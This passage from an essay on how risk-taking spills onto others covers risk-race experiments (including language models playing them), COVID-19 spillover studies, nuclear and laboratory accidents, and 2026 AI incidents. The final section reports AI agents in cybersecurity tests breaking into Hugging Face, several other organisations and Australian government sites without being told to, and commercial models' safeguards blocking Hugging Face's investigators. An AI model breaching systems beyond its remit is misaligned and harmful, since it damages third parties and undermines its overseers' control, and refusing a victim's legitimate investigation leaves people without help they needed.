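with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and it cost the other player nothing. In the terms used earlier, this is contained risk.

The next table shows what one player could expect to earn, in units, if each player made the same choice throughout.

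| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Only this player always Unsafe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Only the rival always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At 10%, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does, and both players earn slightly more when both choose it. At 60% and 90%, a player who must choose one action for the whole race does best by matching the rival.

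But a player could also play Unsafe just once, which is enough to win the whole prize in a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, one Unsafe round carries only a 10% risk, and the player's expected earnings rise from 59 to about 99. The rival's expected earnings fall from 59 to 8.6, entirely because of the competition for the prize, since the rival faces no risk of a setback.

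Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. The 338 participants in the main analysis chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%.

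The rate was 64.0% in the 10% treatment, which was added later. This is higher than in the other two treatments, but the difference is only just statistically significant. The treatments also ran at different times and drew different people, which weakens the comparison. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% treatment and 23% in the 60% treatment. With controls for nationality and other characteristics, the maximum risk has no clear effect.

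### How players responded to a rival

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for either prediction, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. For someone who had just played Safe and was in an average position, a rival's Unsafe choice was associated with a rise in the chance of playing Unsafe from, say, 50% to about 65%.

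The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and the result depends on the method. In the statistical model they had registered, which allows each pair its own general level of recklessness, the same rise is from 50% to about 57% and is just short of statistical significance. That model may understate the response, because the players were strangers matched at random, so differences between pairs should come mostly from the players' influence on each other. Neither analysis can prove that one player's choice caused the other's.

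The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe next, but this result is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After choosing Unsafe, a player who was further ahead was slightly more likely to choose it again. The effect of position is hard to isolate, partly because Unsafe moves a player forward faster, so reckless players tend to be ahead.

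To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which people copy strategies that earn more. If people nearly always copy the better strategy, the model predicts close to 100% Unsafe play at maximum risks of 10% and 60%, but only about 2% at 90%. Real players did not show this drop. The model fits them best when a strategy that earns 50 units more than another has only about a 62% chance of being copied, so habit and chance still have a large influence on which strategy people use.

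The experiment is therefore some evidence that competitive pressure leads people to take more risk when a rival does, even if an accident would harm nobody else. The game doesn't show whether players would have held back if a setback had also wiped out their rival's earnings.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had AI language models play the same game, mostly against copies of themselves. They first checked whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly updated the state of the race in only 22.2% of tests, and correctly calculated an expected payoff in 16.7%.

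A model that can recite the rules may therefore still choose moves without tracking who is ahead. The model's choices also depended on details that should not have mattered. When Pham and colleagues replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, the story around the game affected the model's play when P meant Safe but not when Q did.

Pham and colleagues did not run the same check on the seven models whose play they compared with people's, so we can't say whether those models made the same mistakes. The models differed widely. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17% of the time and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came close to people at 54%, but similar averages can hide different patterns of play. When Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while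 most of the models showed only a few.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. This is the most profitable pattern in the earlier table for two players who make the same choice throughout, and people's choices were far from it. The result is limited evidence of cooperation because the model played a copy of itself, which had the same tendencies and nearly the same instructions.

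The models were told what kind of person they were, and switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to how they played. A model's behaviour in this game may therefore depend more on its prompt than on any settled attitude to risk, and models are a poor substitute for human participants here.

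Pham and colleagues also reanalysed the human data and got almost exactly the same numbers as Fernández Domingos and Han. This confirms the original calculations but doesn't replicate the experiment, which would require new human players.

The experiment also included races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so between 84% and 87% of the time. These results don't settle whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

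### Small stakes and reversible losses

Players in Milinski's game could lose at most the €40 they had just received. In the race, a player who suffered a setback still kept the fixed £2 payment and any winnings from the earlier gamble. Nobody could end up poorer than when they arrived, whereas people can lose far more in a catastrophe than the prize was worth. Paying participants more wouldn't solve this by itself, because if the prize and the possible loss both grow a hundredfold, someone who cares only about average earnings faces much the same choice.

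The race also rewards recklessness by letting a player who finishes behind keep all earnings from the rounds, however many Unsafe choices they made. In a global catastrophe, no country or company could escape the harm by coming second. With a maximum risk of 90%, a player whose rival always plays Unsafe would earn most by playing Safe once, falling behind and then playing Unsafe for the rest of the race. This would earn 16.6 units, compared with 6.8 for matching the rival throughout and perhaps sharing the prize.

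The chances of loss are also unrealistic. Players faced known risks of 10% to 90%, but people who take catastrophic risks usually deal with much smaller probabilities that nobody can measure well. An experimenter can also simulate the same disaster with 25 groups and count how many avoid it, while a civilization gets only one attempt.

Everyone in these games had also agreed to take part, and no outsider could lose anything. The games can therefore show how people treat others who face the same danger and have the same choices, but not whether players would give any weight to an outsider who could be harmed, such as a third climber on the rope. They also don't test the airline example, in which a neighbour's carelessness makes one's own protection less worthwhile. And people in governments and companies, who answer to voters, boards or shareholders, make most of the decisions that matter.

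Laboratory experiments are better at showing which way behaviour moves when one rule changes than at giving figures that apply elsewhere. Barrett and Dannenberg kept the stakes, the group size and the size of the disaster the same and varied only what players knew about the threshold, so that difference must have caused cooperation to collapse. There is no reason to expect the same 16-chip limit in other settings. The logic behind the limit should still apply, because one party gains less from a little more care as the range of possible thresholds widens.

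Even at the 90% risk, Milinski's groups often missed a target that they knew and could afford to meet. Countries face harder versions of the problem, though they can do things that the players couldn't, such as signing treaties, inspecting one another and punishing those who don't contribute.

In *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, Szekely, Lipari and colleagues reported that a shared risk strengthens people's sense of how much they should contribute and makes them cooperate more. In 2024, Vriens and colleagues checked whether living through a real disaster changes how people play. They compared two long-term experiments of this kind, one from before Covid-19 and one from after it began. Contributions, success rates and people's views of what they ought to give were mostly the same in both.

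## Measured spillovers in the COVID-19 pandemic

In the laboratory games, the experimenter decided who would lose money when a risk turned out badly. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people put others in real danger, and researchers had to work out afterwards who had been harmed and how much, using surveys, vaccination records, virus genomes and mobile phone data.

### Avoided, postponed and shifted infections

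Researchers usually measure a spillover by comparing people who were exposed to someone else's caution or carelessness with similar people who weren't. If the comparison ends too early, it can't distinguish infections that were prevented from those that were only postponed. Suppose 50 people in a careful town have caught a disease by the summer, compared with 150 in a careless town of the same size, but a year later both towns have had 400 infections. A study that ended in the summer would count 100 infections as prevented when caution had only postponed them.

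Postponing infections can still greatly reduce deaths. If a vaccine arrives in the meantime and cuts the risk of death per infection from 1% to 0.1%, 100 postponed infections cause 0.1 expected deaths instead of 1. Postponing them therefore provides 90% of the benefit of preventing them.

In a comparison between groups, shifted risk can also look like added risk. Suppose two groups would each have had 100 infections, but caution in one group shifts 20 of its infections to the other. The study would find 80 infections in the cautious group and 120 in the other, a difference of 40, even though the caution prevented no infections overall.

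Researchers could detect postponement by following both groups for longer. If caution only delayed infections, the careful group should later have more infections than the other group, because fewer of its members are immune. This was hard for Covid-19 because the comparison groups soon got vaccines too and many people caught the disease more than once.

### Contacts in Germany's first wave

Quaas, Meya and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 3,501 Germans between 20 and 27 March 2020 for *The social cost of contacts* (2021). On average, respondents said they had cut their close physical contacts to about 25% of normal. Asked why they took precautions, they gave 52% of the weight to protecting themselves and their households, 30% to protecting other family and close friends, and 18% to protecting everyone else.

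Quaas and colleagues used the amount of contact people gave up to infer how bad those people thought an infection would be. They used people's stated reasons to estimate how much contact each group would have had if its members had been purely selfish. They then used an SIR model to calculate the level of contact that would have been best for everyone.

| Contacts as a share of normal | If purely selfish | As reported | Best for everyone |
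|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 60 | 40% | 29% | 3% |
| Women under 60 | 29% | 21% | 2% |
| Men aged 60 and over | 37% | 27% | 5% |
| Women aged 60 and over | 31% | 23% | 4% |

The gap between selfish and ideal behaviour was widest for younger men, at 37 percentage points. It was about 27 points for women of either age group. Concern for others closed around 30% of the gap in every group. In the model, when everyone behaves selfishly, an infection costs society about twice as much as it costs the infected person. At the much lower level of infection that would be best for everyone, it costs society more than five times as much as it costs the infected person.

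These ratios are in the same range as Bethune and Korinek's, but that is weak confirmation because both sets come from SIR models. The survey recorded what people said they did and why, but not whom they infected, so the estimate of harm to others comes from the model, which treats careless contact as added risk.

The survey question also counted protecting one's household as protecting oneself. Some of the caution that Quaas and colleagues treat as selfish was therefore meant to protect a partner or a child. If they had separated the two motives, their estimate of purely selfish contact would have been higher and the gap wider.

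Herd immunity can shift infections only once many people are immune, and Germany was far from that point. By August 2020 it had recorded about 275 cases per 100,000 people, and more than 99% of the population was still susceptible. But almost everyone who had escaped infection in the first wave could therefore still catch the disease later. The model assumes that a vaccine ends the epidemic after 72 weeks, so anyone still uninfected by then never catches the disease. Real vaccines gave less complete protection, although they made later infections less dangerous.

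### Vaccinated people and the people they live with

Vaccination records give more direct evidence, because researchers can check whether one person's vaccination was followed by fewer infections among others. But families who get vaccinated may also be more careful in other ways.

Freedman, Sacks and colleagues (2026), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Vaccines*, avoided this problem by comparing adults in the US state of Indiana who lived with a 12-year-old to those who lived with an 11-year-old. The 12-year-olds could get a Covid-19 vaccine in May 2021, but the 11-year-olds had to wait until November. The two groups of adults were otherwise similar, and in an earlier version of the study (2023) their vaccination rates were almost identical before and after May. If fewer of the adults living with 12-year-olds became infected, the likely reason was the child's vaccine.

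Vaccination reduced cases among the vaccinated children by 80%. The effect on the rest of the household was about three-quarters as large, compared with about half in the earlier version. If every household benefited equally, then for every 100 cases vaccination prevented among the vaccinated children, it would prevent about 75 among the people they lived with, or about 43% of the total.

This is good evidence of added risk within households. It is less clear that the added risk is an externality in the strict sense, because parents deciding whether to vaccinate a child have every reason to consider the danger to themselves. Freedman and colleagues argue that if a vaccine mainly protects the people closest to the recipient, private arrangements may come close to the right level of vaccination without a mandate.

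They also tested whether vaccinating pupils protected their schoolmates. Some sixth-graders in Indiana, aged 11 and 12, attend middle schools, where older pupils could get the vaccine, while others attend elementary schools, where almost nobody could. The share of vaccinated schoolmates rose by 23 percentage points more in the middle schools, but sixth-graders there had no fewer infections than those in elementary schools. The 2026 version also finds no protection for schoolmates.

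Most of the adults who benefited were vaccinated. In the families whose decision depended on when the child became eligible, about 80% of adults had been vaccinated by December 2021. This may be why the earlier version found no clear drop in hospital visits for Covid-19 among adults. The data in that version end in December 2021, when the Omicron variant had just begun to spread, so they can't show how many of the infections were only postponed.

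Studies of unvaccinated relatives are closer to the case of an unprotected bystander. *The indirect effect of mRNA-based COVID-19 vaccination on healthcare workers' unvaccinated household members* (Salo, Hägg and colleagues, 2022) estimated that in Finland, a healthcare worker's vaccination reduced infections among unvaccinated adults in the same home by 39% eight weeks after the second dose, with a plausible range of 19% to 54%. The estimate for children was smaller and not statistically significant. *Factors Associated With Household Transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, a review, cites a Scottish study that found 30% fewer cases in the households of vaccinated healthcare workers.

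A Swedish study found much larger effects, but its design probably exaggerates them. *Association Between Risk of COVID-19 Infection in Nonimmune Individuals and COVID-19 Immunity* (Nordström, Ballin and Nordström, 2021) reported that people without immunity were 45% to 97% less likely to catch Covid-19 if they lived with immune relatives, with larger reductions for those who lived with more of them. Immunity could come from a vaccine or an earlier infection. In families of five with nobody immune, 70% of people were diagnosed within about six weeks, compared with 3% in families of two.

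A rate of 70% is far too high for ordinary Swedish families. It probably arose because Nordström and colleagues chose people for the study partly because they had a diagnosis or vaccination at any time up to the end of follow-up. Families with no immune members could then enter the study because a member was about to fall ill, which would make immune relatives look more protective than they were.

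Workers' exposure to infection can also put their households at risk. *SARS-CoV-2 risk in household contacts of healthcare workers* followed 2,406 Swiss healthcare workers for a year. With each step up in a worker's exposure to Covid-19 patients, the odds that someone in the household tested positive rose by 8%. Those odds were 35% lower for workers who wore respirator masks with these patients. These are only correlations, since the study didn't establish who infected whom, and workers who wore respirators may also have been more careful at home.

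A campaign in the Austrian district of Schwaz suggests that vaccinating many people at once can protect people beyond their own households. According to *Can high COVID-19 vaccination rates in adults help protect unvaccinated children?*, coverage among people aged 16 to 50 rose from 5% to 60%, and infections among unvaccinated children fell by 40% to 65% compared with similar districts.

The results from Schwaz and the Indiana schools don't necessarily conflict. The Austrian campaign raised coverage by 55 percentage points among adults, including many of the children's parents, whereas the Indiana comparison involved a difference of 23 points among schoolmates. Much of the district-wide effect in Schwaz could therefore be the sum of protection within households. The comparison with other districts points to added risk, although it depends on infections there being a good guide to what would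 have happened in Schwaz without the campaign.

### Masks in Bangladeshi villages

In *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (2022) randomly chose 300 of 600 villages for a campaign that gave out free masks, explained why they mattered and sent people to remind those not wearing them. Random assignment should remove most differences between the two groups of villages in how careful people were. *Instrumental variables for implementation science* reports that 42.3% of people wore masks in the campaign villages, compared with 13.3% in the others. In *A conversation with Jason Abaluck*, Abaluck says that Covid-19 rates were about 10% lower in the campaign villages.

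The trial measured the effect on whole villages, so it can't show how much a mask protected the wearer and how much it protected others. If a mask cuts the wearer's own risk by a third and does nothing for others, raising mask-wearing from 13.3% to 42.3% would reduce infections by about 10%. Leaving aside later rounds of infection, the reduction would be about the same if a mask does nothing for the wearer but makes an infected wearer a third less likely to infect others. The risk of going without a mask falls on the person who does so in the first case and entirely on other people in the second.

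A different design could separate the protection masks give their wearers from the protection they give others. Researchers could offer masks to a random half of the households in some villages, then compare the other half with households in villages where nobody received an offer. Any difference between those two groups would be protection from other people's masks. According to *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*, a review of such trials, the Bangladeshi trial gave some households messages about protecting themselves and others messages about protecting their neighbours. Comparing the messages can show which one persuades people to wear a mask, but not whom the mask protects.

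Even the 10% figure is disputed. The trial counted people who had reported symptoms and had antibodies to the virus in their blood. *Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial* reports that the two groups of villages had significantly different numbers of participants, and attributes this to staff knowing which villages were getting masks. If staff signed up 11,000 people in the mask villages and 10,000 in the others, and found 100 cases in each group, the rate would be 9% lower in the mask villages even if masks had prevented no infections.

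The reanalysis found that the fall in cases was about as large as the imbalance in group sizes and was not statistically significant under its simpler tests. The trial is therefore good evidence that a campaign can get people to wear masks, but much weaker evidence that their masks protected others. The trial also measured infections over only a few months, so some infections it counted as avoided may only have been delayed until a later wave.

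### A conference in Boston

Genetic tracing can show how far an outbreak from a single event spread. Contact tracing linked about 100 cases to an international meeting that the biotechnology company Biogen held in Boston on 26 and 27 February 2020. Lemieux, Siddle and colleagues sequenced the virus from 28 of these cases and found the same mutation in all of them (*Phylogenetic analysis of SARS-CoV-2 in Boston highlights the impact of superspreading events*, 2020).

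The mutation worked as a marker because it was unknown in the United States before the conference, and the only early samples with it elsewhere came from two patients in France. Viruses with the mutation that later appeared in other American states had therefore probably come through Boston. Lemieux and colleagues multiplied each state's case count by the share of its sequenced viruses that had the marker. They estimated that 245,000 American cases by 1 November 2020 descended from the conference, with a range of 205,000 to 300,000.

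A second mutation gives a stricter test because it probably arose at the conference, in which case it can't have reached the country by another route. By that measure, the conference led to about 88,000 cases. But only some of the infected participants carried this mutation, so the figure leaves out many cases that trace back to the others.

Many of the people infected had no connection with the company. The conference marker appeared in 54% of virus samples from guests and staff at Boston's homeless shelters. In an outbreak at a nearby nursing home, 82 of 97 residents caught the virus and 24 died within two weeks of testing positive. The nursing home's strain made up only 1% of later samples from the area. The conference did less visible damage at first, but its participants were mobile and went home to places where the virus could keep spreading.

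The 245,000 cases descended from the conference include people who would otherwise have caught another strain, since the virus entered the Boston area more than 120 separate times that spring. If half of the 245,000 would have been infected anyway by November, the conference added about 122,000 cases. Without the conference, fewer early cases might also have led people to relax precautions sooner. The tracing shows that risk taken in one place reached strangers across the country. It makes added risk very likely, but doesn't establish how much was added or how many infections would only have happened later.

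### The Sturgis motorcycle rally

About 460,000 people attended a ten-day motorcycle rally in Sturgis, South Dakota, in August 2020. The rally did not require masks, although the danger was well known by then. *COVID-19 Outbreak Associated with a 10-Day Motorcycle Rally in a Neighboring State* (Firestone, Wienkes and colleagues, 2020) reports 51 cases in neighbouring Minnesota among people infected at the rally and 35 among their contacts. Of these 86 patients, four were hospitalised and one died.

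The economist Dhaval Dave and colleagues reached a much larger figure in an early version of *The Contagion Externality of a Superspreading Event* (2020). They used mobile phone data to find the counties that had sent the most people to the rally, then compared case growth there with that in counties that had sent nobody. From this they estimated that the rally had led to about 267,000 cases across the United States by 2 September.

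The demographer Jennifer Dowd objected in the magazine *Slate* that the method assumes cases in the two groups of counties would have followed parallel paths without the rally. That assumption is risky in an epidemic, because a small difference in how fast a disease spreads soon becomes a large difference in cases. If places that sent many riders were also relaxing precautions faster for other reasons, the method would wrongly attribute the resulting cases to the rally.

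The total is also hard to reconcile with how quickly the disease spreads. If 5% of attendees, or 23,000 people, had caught the virus, each infection would have had to lead, on average, to more than ten further recorded cases in less than a month.

But contact tracing in Minnesota surely missed some cases. *Looking under the lamp-post*, a study of how well American contact tracing worked, notes that only 41 of the 86 patients reported any close contacts, and that the official report on the outbreak doesn't specify how many of the 102 contacts took a test. The study also cites a narrower result from the county comparison, that cases rose by 6.4% to 12.5% in the counties outside South Dakota that had sent the most people, relative to counties that had sent none. This estimate is more believable than the national total, but it relies on the same assumption about parallel paths.

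Contact tracing provides good evidence that the rally added some risk for people who did not attend, because it found infections among attendees' household members and colleagues. The county comparison is closer to a correlation. Neither followed people long enough to show whether those infected because of the rally would have caught the virus that winter anyway.

### Policies that cross borders

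A government's decisions can affect people elsewhere by changing how they behave, even if nobody carries the virus across the border. In *Interdependence and the cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19* (2020), David Holtz and colleagues studied this effect in the United States. They combined movement data from more than 27 million mobile devices with the dates of state stay-at-home orders and the Facebook connections between places.

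Movement in a state fell about as much when a third of the states to which it had close social or geographic ties issued stay-at-home orders as when the state issued its own. People travel less when the places they would visit have closed, and they hear from friends elsewhere about the danger. Caution in one place led to caution in another, which resembles competitive pressure in reverse. In most epidemic models, people instead relax once others take care.

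States with close ties also tend to face similar outbreaks and hear the same news at the same time, so it is hard to be sure that one state's order caused the change in another. Holtz and colleagues measured movement and contact but not the infections that followed. Their result is evidence that risk-taking in one state depends on policy in others, but it is not a direct measure of how many infections were added, shifted or postponed.

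*Assessing the impact of coordinated COVID-19 exit strategies across Europe* (Nick Ruktanonchai and colleagues, 2020) used mobile phone data on travel to simulate what would happen if countries left lockdown at different times. If well-connected countries with strict measures ended them too early, a new epidemic across the continent could begin up to five weeks sooner. If countries locked down and reopened at the same time, they would need half as many lockdowns to stop the virus from spreading within Europe.

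The simulated early exit adds risk for other countries, but the data cover travel, not the effect of an uncoordinated exit on infections. Stopping transmission would prevent infections permanently as long as travellers didn't bring the virus back, but a five-week delay might only postpone them. If cases double every ten days, a country whose epidemic starts five weeks later has about one-eleventh as many cases on any given date early in the wave. It keeps that advantage only if a vaccine arrives before its epidemic catches up.

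## Accidents on record: nuclear plants, biological laboratories and AI tests

Researchers studying the pandemic could rarely say who had infected whom. Accidents at reactors, laboratories and AI companies usually leave clearer evidence of who took the risk, whom it harmed, who paid and what changed afterwards.

### Chernobyl and its neighbours

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded during a safety test at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Ukraine, then part of the Soviet Union. The Soviet state had designed the reactor and ran the plant, so it took the risk. Two workers died that night, and 28 workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness within months. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people from the surrounding area that year.

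The wind carried radioactive material from the 1986 Chernobyl accident across much of Europe. The United Nations committee on the effects of radiation examined about 20,000 cases of thyroid cancer among people who were under 18 at the time and lived in Belarus, Ukraine or the worst-affected parts of Russia, and attributed about a quarter of them to the accident. For Europe as a whole, Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues estimated in 2006 that the fallout would cause about 41,000 cancers by 2065, with very wide margins of error.

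Europeans would develop several hundred million cancers from other causes over the same period, so a patient in Austria or Norway could never prove that Chernobyl had caused their cancer. Liability was therefore useless for most of the cancers abroad, even though everyone knew where the fallout had come from. The Soviet Union had also not joined the treaties on nuclear liability, and it paid other countries nothing.

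Other governments compensated their own farmers for losses from the Chernobyl fallout. Britain restricted the sale of sheep from nearly 10,000 farms and lifted the last restrictions only in 2012. More than 40 governments also helped pay for the €1.5 billion steel arch that now covers the reactor, so taxpayers in countries that the fallout had reached paid for containment as well as compensation.

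The Soviet government had told nobody abroad about the explosion at Chernobyl. Other countries learned of it two days later, when radiation set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant. Within five months, governments agreed on a treaty that requires a country to report any nuclear accident that could affect its neighbours. The treaty gives neighbours time to protect themselves, but it doesn't require the country responsible for an accident to pay for the damage.

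### American plants that inspect one another

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, did much less harm to outsiders. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, about 2 million people nearby received an average extra dose of 0.01 millisieverts, less than a chest X-ray gives. The owner lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months. The cleanup lasted until 1993 and cost almost $1 billion, part of which came from the owner's customers, other power companies and taxpayers.

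The radiation risk was almost contained, but other nuclear operators suffered. The regulator issued no new operating licences for almost a year, and new safety rules made plants more expensive to build and run. Public trust in nuclear power worked like a weakest-link good, because the worst-run plant could ruin that trust for every operator.

The US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other power companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO shows the grades to chief executives in private, and the industry's own insurer uses them to set premiums. Joseph Rees described the system in a 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*, whose title refers to each operator's exposure to the others' mistakes.

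INPO's influence was clearest at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. INPO had criticised the plant for years, and INPO's president told the owner's board that the company's management was at fault. The company's chief executive and its president both left soon afterwards. But INPO's private pressure had not fixed the plant before the regulator stepped in, and Rees thinks INPO gets much of its power from the threat of government action.

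Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell steeply in the 1980s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but regulation became stricter over the same years and there was no comparison group of plants without inspections. Keeping the grades secret makes plant managers more willing to speak openly, but it is also a weakness because people who live near a plant can't find out how it did.

Most of the American power companies that founded INPO had local monopolies at the time, so they could show their problems to each other's engineers without risking the loss of customers to each other. AI developers compete with each other, so they have more to lose from letting each other's staff inside.

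### A limit on what operators owe

American nuclear operators also share the cost of each other's accidents. The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 and has extended to the end of 2065, requires $500 million of liability insurance at each site with a large reactor. If the damage exceeds that, every operator owes up to about $166 million for each reactor it owns, payable in yearly instalments of about $25 million, whichever plant had the accident. The insurance and the shared payments from 95 reactors total about $16.3 billion.

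Beyond that sum, operators owe the public nothing more. Congress would have to decide whether taxpayers should pay the rest.

If an accident did $100 billion of damage, the fund would cover about 16% of it. A company whose only reactor had the accident would pay $166 million on top of its insurance premiums, even if it was at fault, and the owners of the other 94 reactors would together pay $15.6 billion. The company would also lose its reactor, which could be worth billions, so its main financial reason to be careful is probably the loss of the plant rather than the damages it would owe.

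The argument for the cap is that victims get money from a fund that exists. Japan's law sets no limit on an operator's liability, but the Tokyo Electric Power Company could not pay for the 2011 accident at its Fukushima plant, where compensation has passed 10 trillion yen. The government took control of the company and advanced the money, which the company and Japan's other nuclear operators are repaying over decades. Unlimited liability couldn't make the company bear the whole loss because the company owed more than it could pay, like the airline that can pay only 300 of the 1,000 it owes.

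A liability cap reduces an operator's incentive to take care if the operator could have paid more than the cap. It therefore affects a large company with many plants more than a single-reactor company with few other assets, which would have gone bankrupt anyway. But the American system gives every operator a reason to care about the others' safety, since each could owe $166 million per reactor for an accident at someone else's plant.

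### Germany's bill for an accident in Japan

German power companies lost their nuclear business because of the accident at Fukushima, although they had nothing to do with it. The German government took eight of the country's 17 reactors offline within days, then passed a law to close the rest by the end of 2022. The last three ran until April 2023. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion for lost output and wasted investment, so taxpayers bore part of the cost.

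The Fukushima accident harmed German nuclear operators, although its radiation did not endanger Germany. Voters and politicians saw the accident as evidence about nuclear power in general, which led to the closure of German plants. The accident was partly relevant to Germany, since Japan was also a rich country with experienced engineers. But a German operator could not have prevented the closures by running its own plants well.

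Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that coal plants replaced much of the electricity lost in the phase-out, and that the added air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. If they are right, the policy shifted risk from people who would have suffered in a nuclear accident to people who breathed smoke from coal plants, and probably raised total risk. The estimate depends on what would have supplied the electricity without the phase-out.

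### A leak in Lanzhou

From 24 July to 20 August 2019, a factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant while making a brucellosis vaccine for animals. Its exhaust carried live *Brucella* bacteria, and the wind blew them towards a veterinary research institute and the surrounding streets. Brucellosis causes fever and joint pain, and can last for years if untreated.

By the end of December 2019, the authorities had reported 181 infections at the institute. By late 2020, they had tested nearly 70,000 people and confirmed 10,528 infections. None of the reported cases was fatal. The infected people lived, worked or studied near the factory and had no part in its decision.

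The factory apologised, and the authorities withdrew its licence for the vaccine and punished eight employees. Compensation payments began in October 2020, more than a year after the leak. The factory's first instalment was 10 million yuan, or about 950 yuan ($140) per confirmed case, which is a small sum for an illness that can keep someone from working for months.

Brucellosis rarely passes from one person to another, so the outbreak stopped with the people who had breathed in the bacteria. A contagious virus could have spread from those 10,000 people to many others.

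### The influenza of 1977

A strain of influenza that had disappeared in 1957 reappeared in 1977, first in north-eastern China and then in the Soviet Union, and soon spread around the world. It mostly infected people under about 26, because older people had been exposed to it before and were immune. A common but rough estimate is 700,000 deaths. Some of those people might otherwise have died of the other strain in circulation, so the number of additional deaths is even less certain.

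The main evidence for a human origin is genetic. Influenza mutates constantly as it spreads, but the 1977 virus was nearly identical to samples from around 1950, so it had probably been frozen for most of the intervening years. The virologist Peter Palese wrote in 2004 that a leading Chinese colleague had told him the outbreak came from vaccine trials on several thousand military recruits.

In 1978, the World Health Organization doubted that the 1977 H1N1 influenza virus had escaped in a laboratory accident, because the Chinese and Soviet laboratories it asked said they had never kept the virus or had not worked with it for a long time. This is weak evidence, since laboratories had reason to deny a mistake. The virus also appeared in several Chinese cities at about the same time, which fits a vaccine trial much better than a single leak. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall reviewed the evidence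 in 2015 and thought a trial was more likely than a laboratory accident.

Nobody has found evidence that the virus was preserved in a natural freezer, such as Arctic ice, but this can't be ruled out. If people did release the virus, they harmed third parties more than any of the other accidents here did, and the victims and their families bore all of that harm. No government has accepted responsibility or paid compensation. The strain's descendants circulated until 2009.

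### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack computer systems. Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They had no instructions to attack it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of the platform's servers and obtained limited private data and credentials.

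OpenAI took the risk to learn what its models could do, and its own customers lost no data or service. The agents also reached some of OpenAI's internal systems, so the company bore part of the risk itself. Fortune (2026) reported that by late July OpenAI had found four other services its agents had breached.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and advised users to replace their access tokens. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the request because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The safeguards that other AI companies use to protect the public from misuse therefore also slowed a victim's investigation.

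Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents had done and, instead of cash, $100 million worth of computing power for people building cyber defences. Jacobs reported in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request. The computing power would help defenders in general more than it would compensate Hugging Face.

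Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an inquiry by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved from 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI had defined. The investigation is therefore much better evidence about that week than about how often such incidents happened.

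### Three more organisations and a government website

Anthropic checked its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations, starting in April. At one, the models reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another incident, harmful code from a model ran on 15 real systems, and the model used what it collected to get further into a security company's infrastructure.

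Of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic had reviewed, six led to these breaches, about one in 23,500. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs and told the affected organisations four days later. It offered to help with repairs at the two organisations it had reached.

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes an email from OpenAI saying that the agent read parts of internal files and created a small test file, but that OpenAI found no evidence the agent had seen patients' records. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

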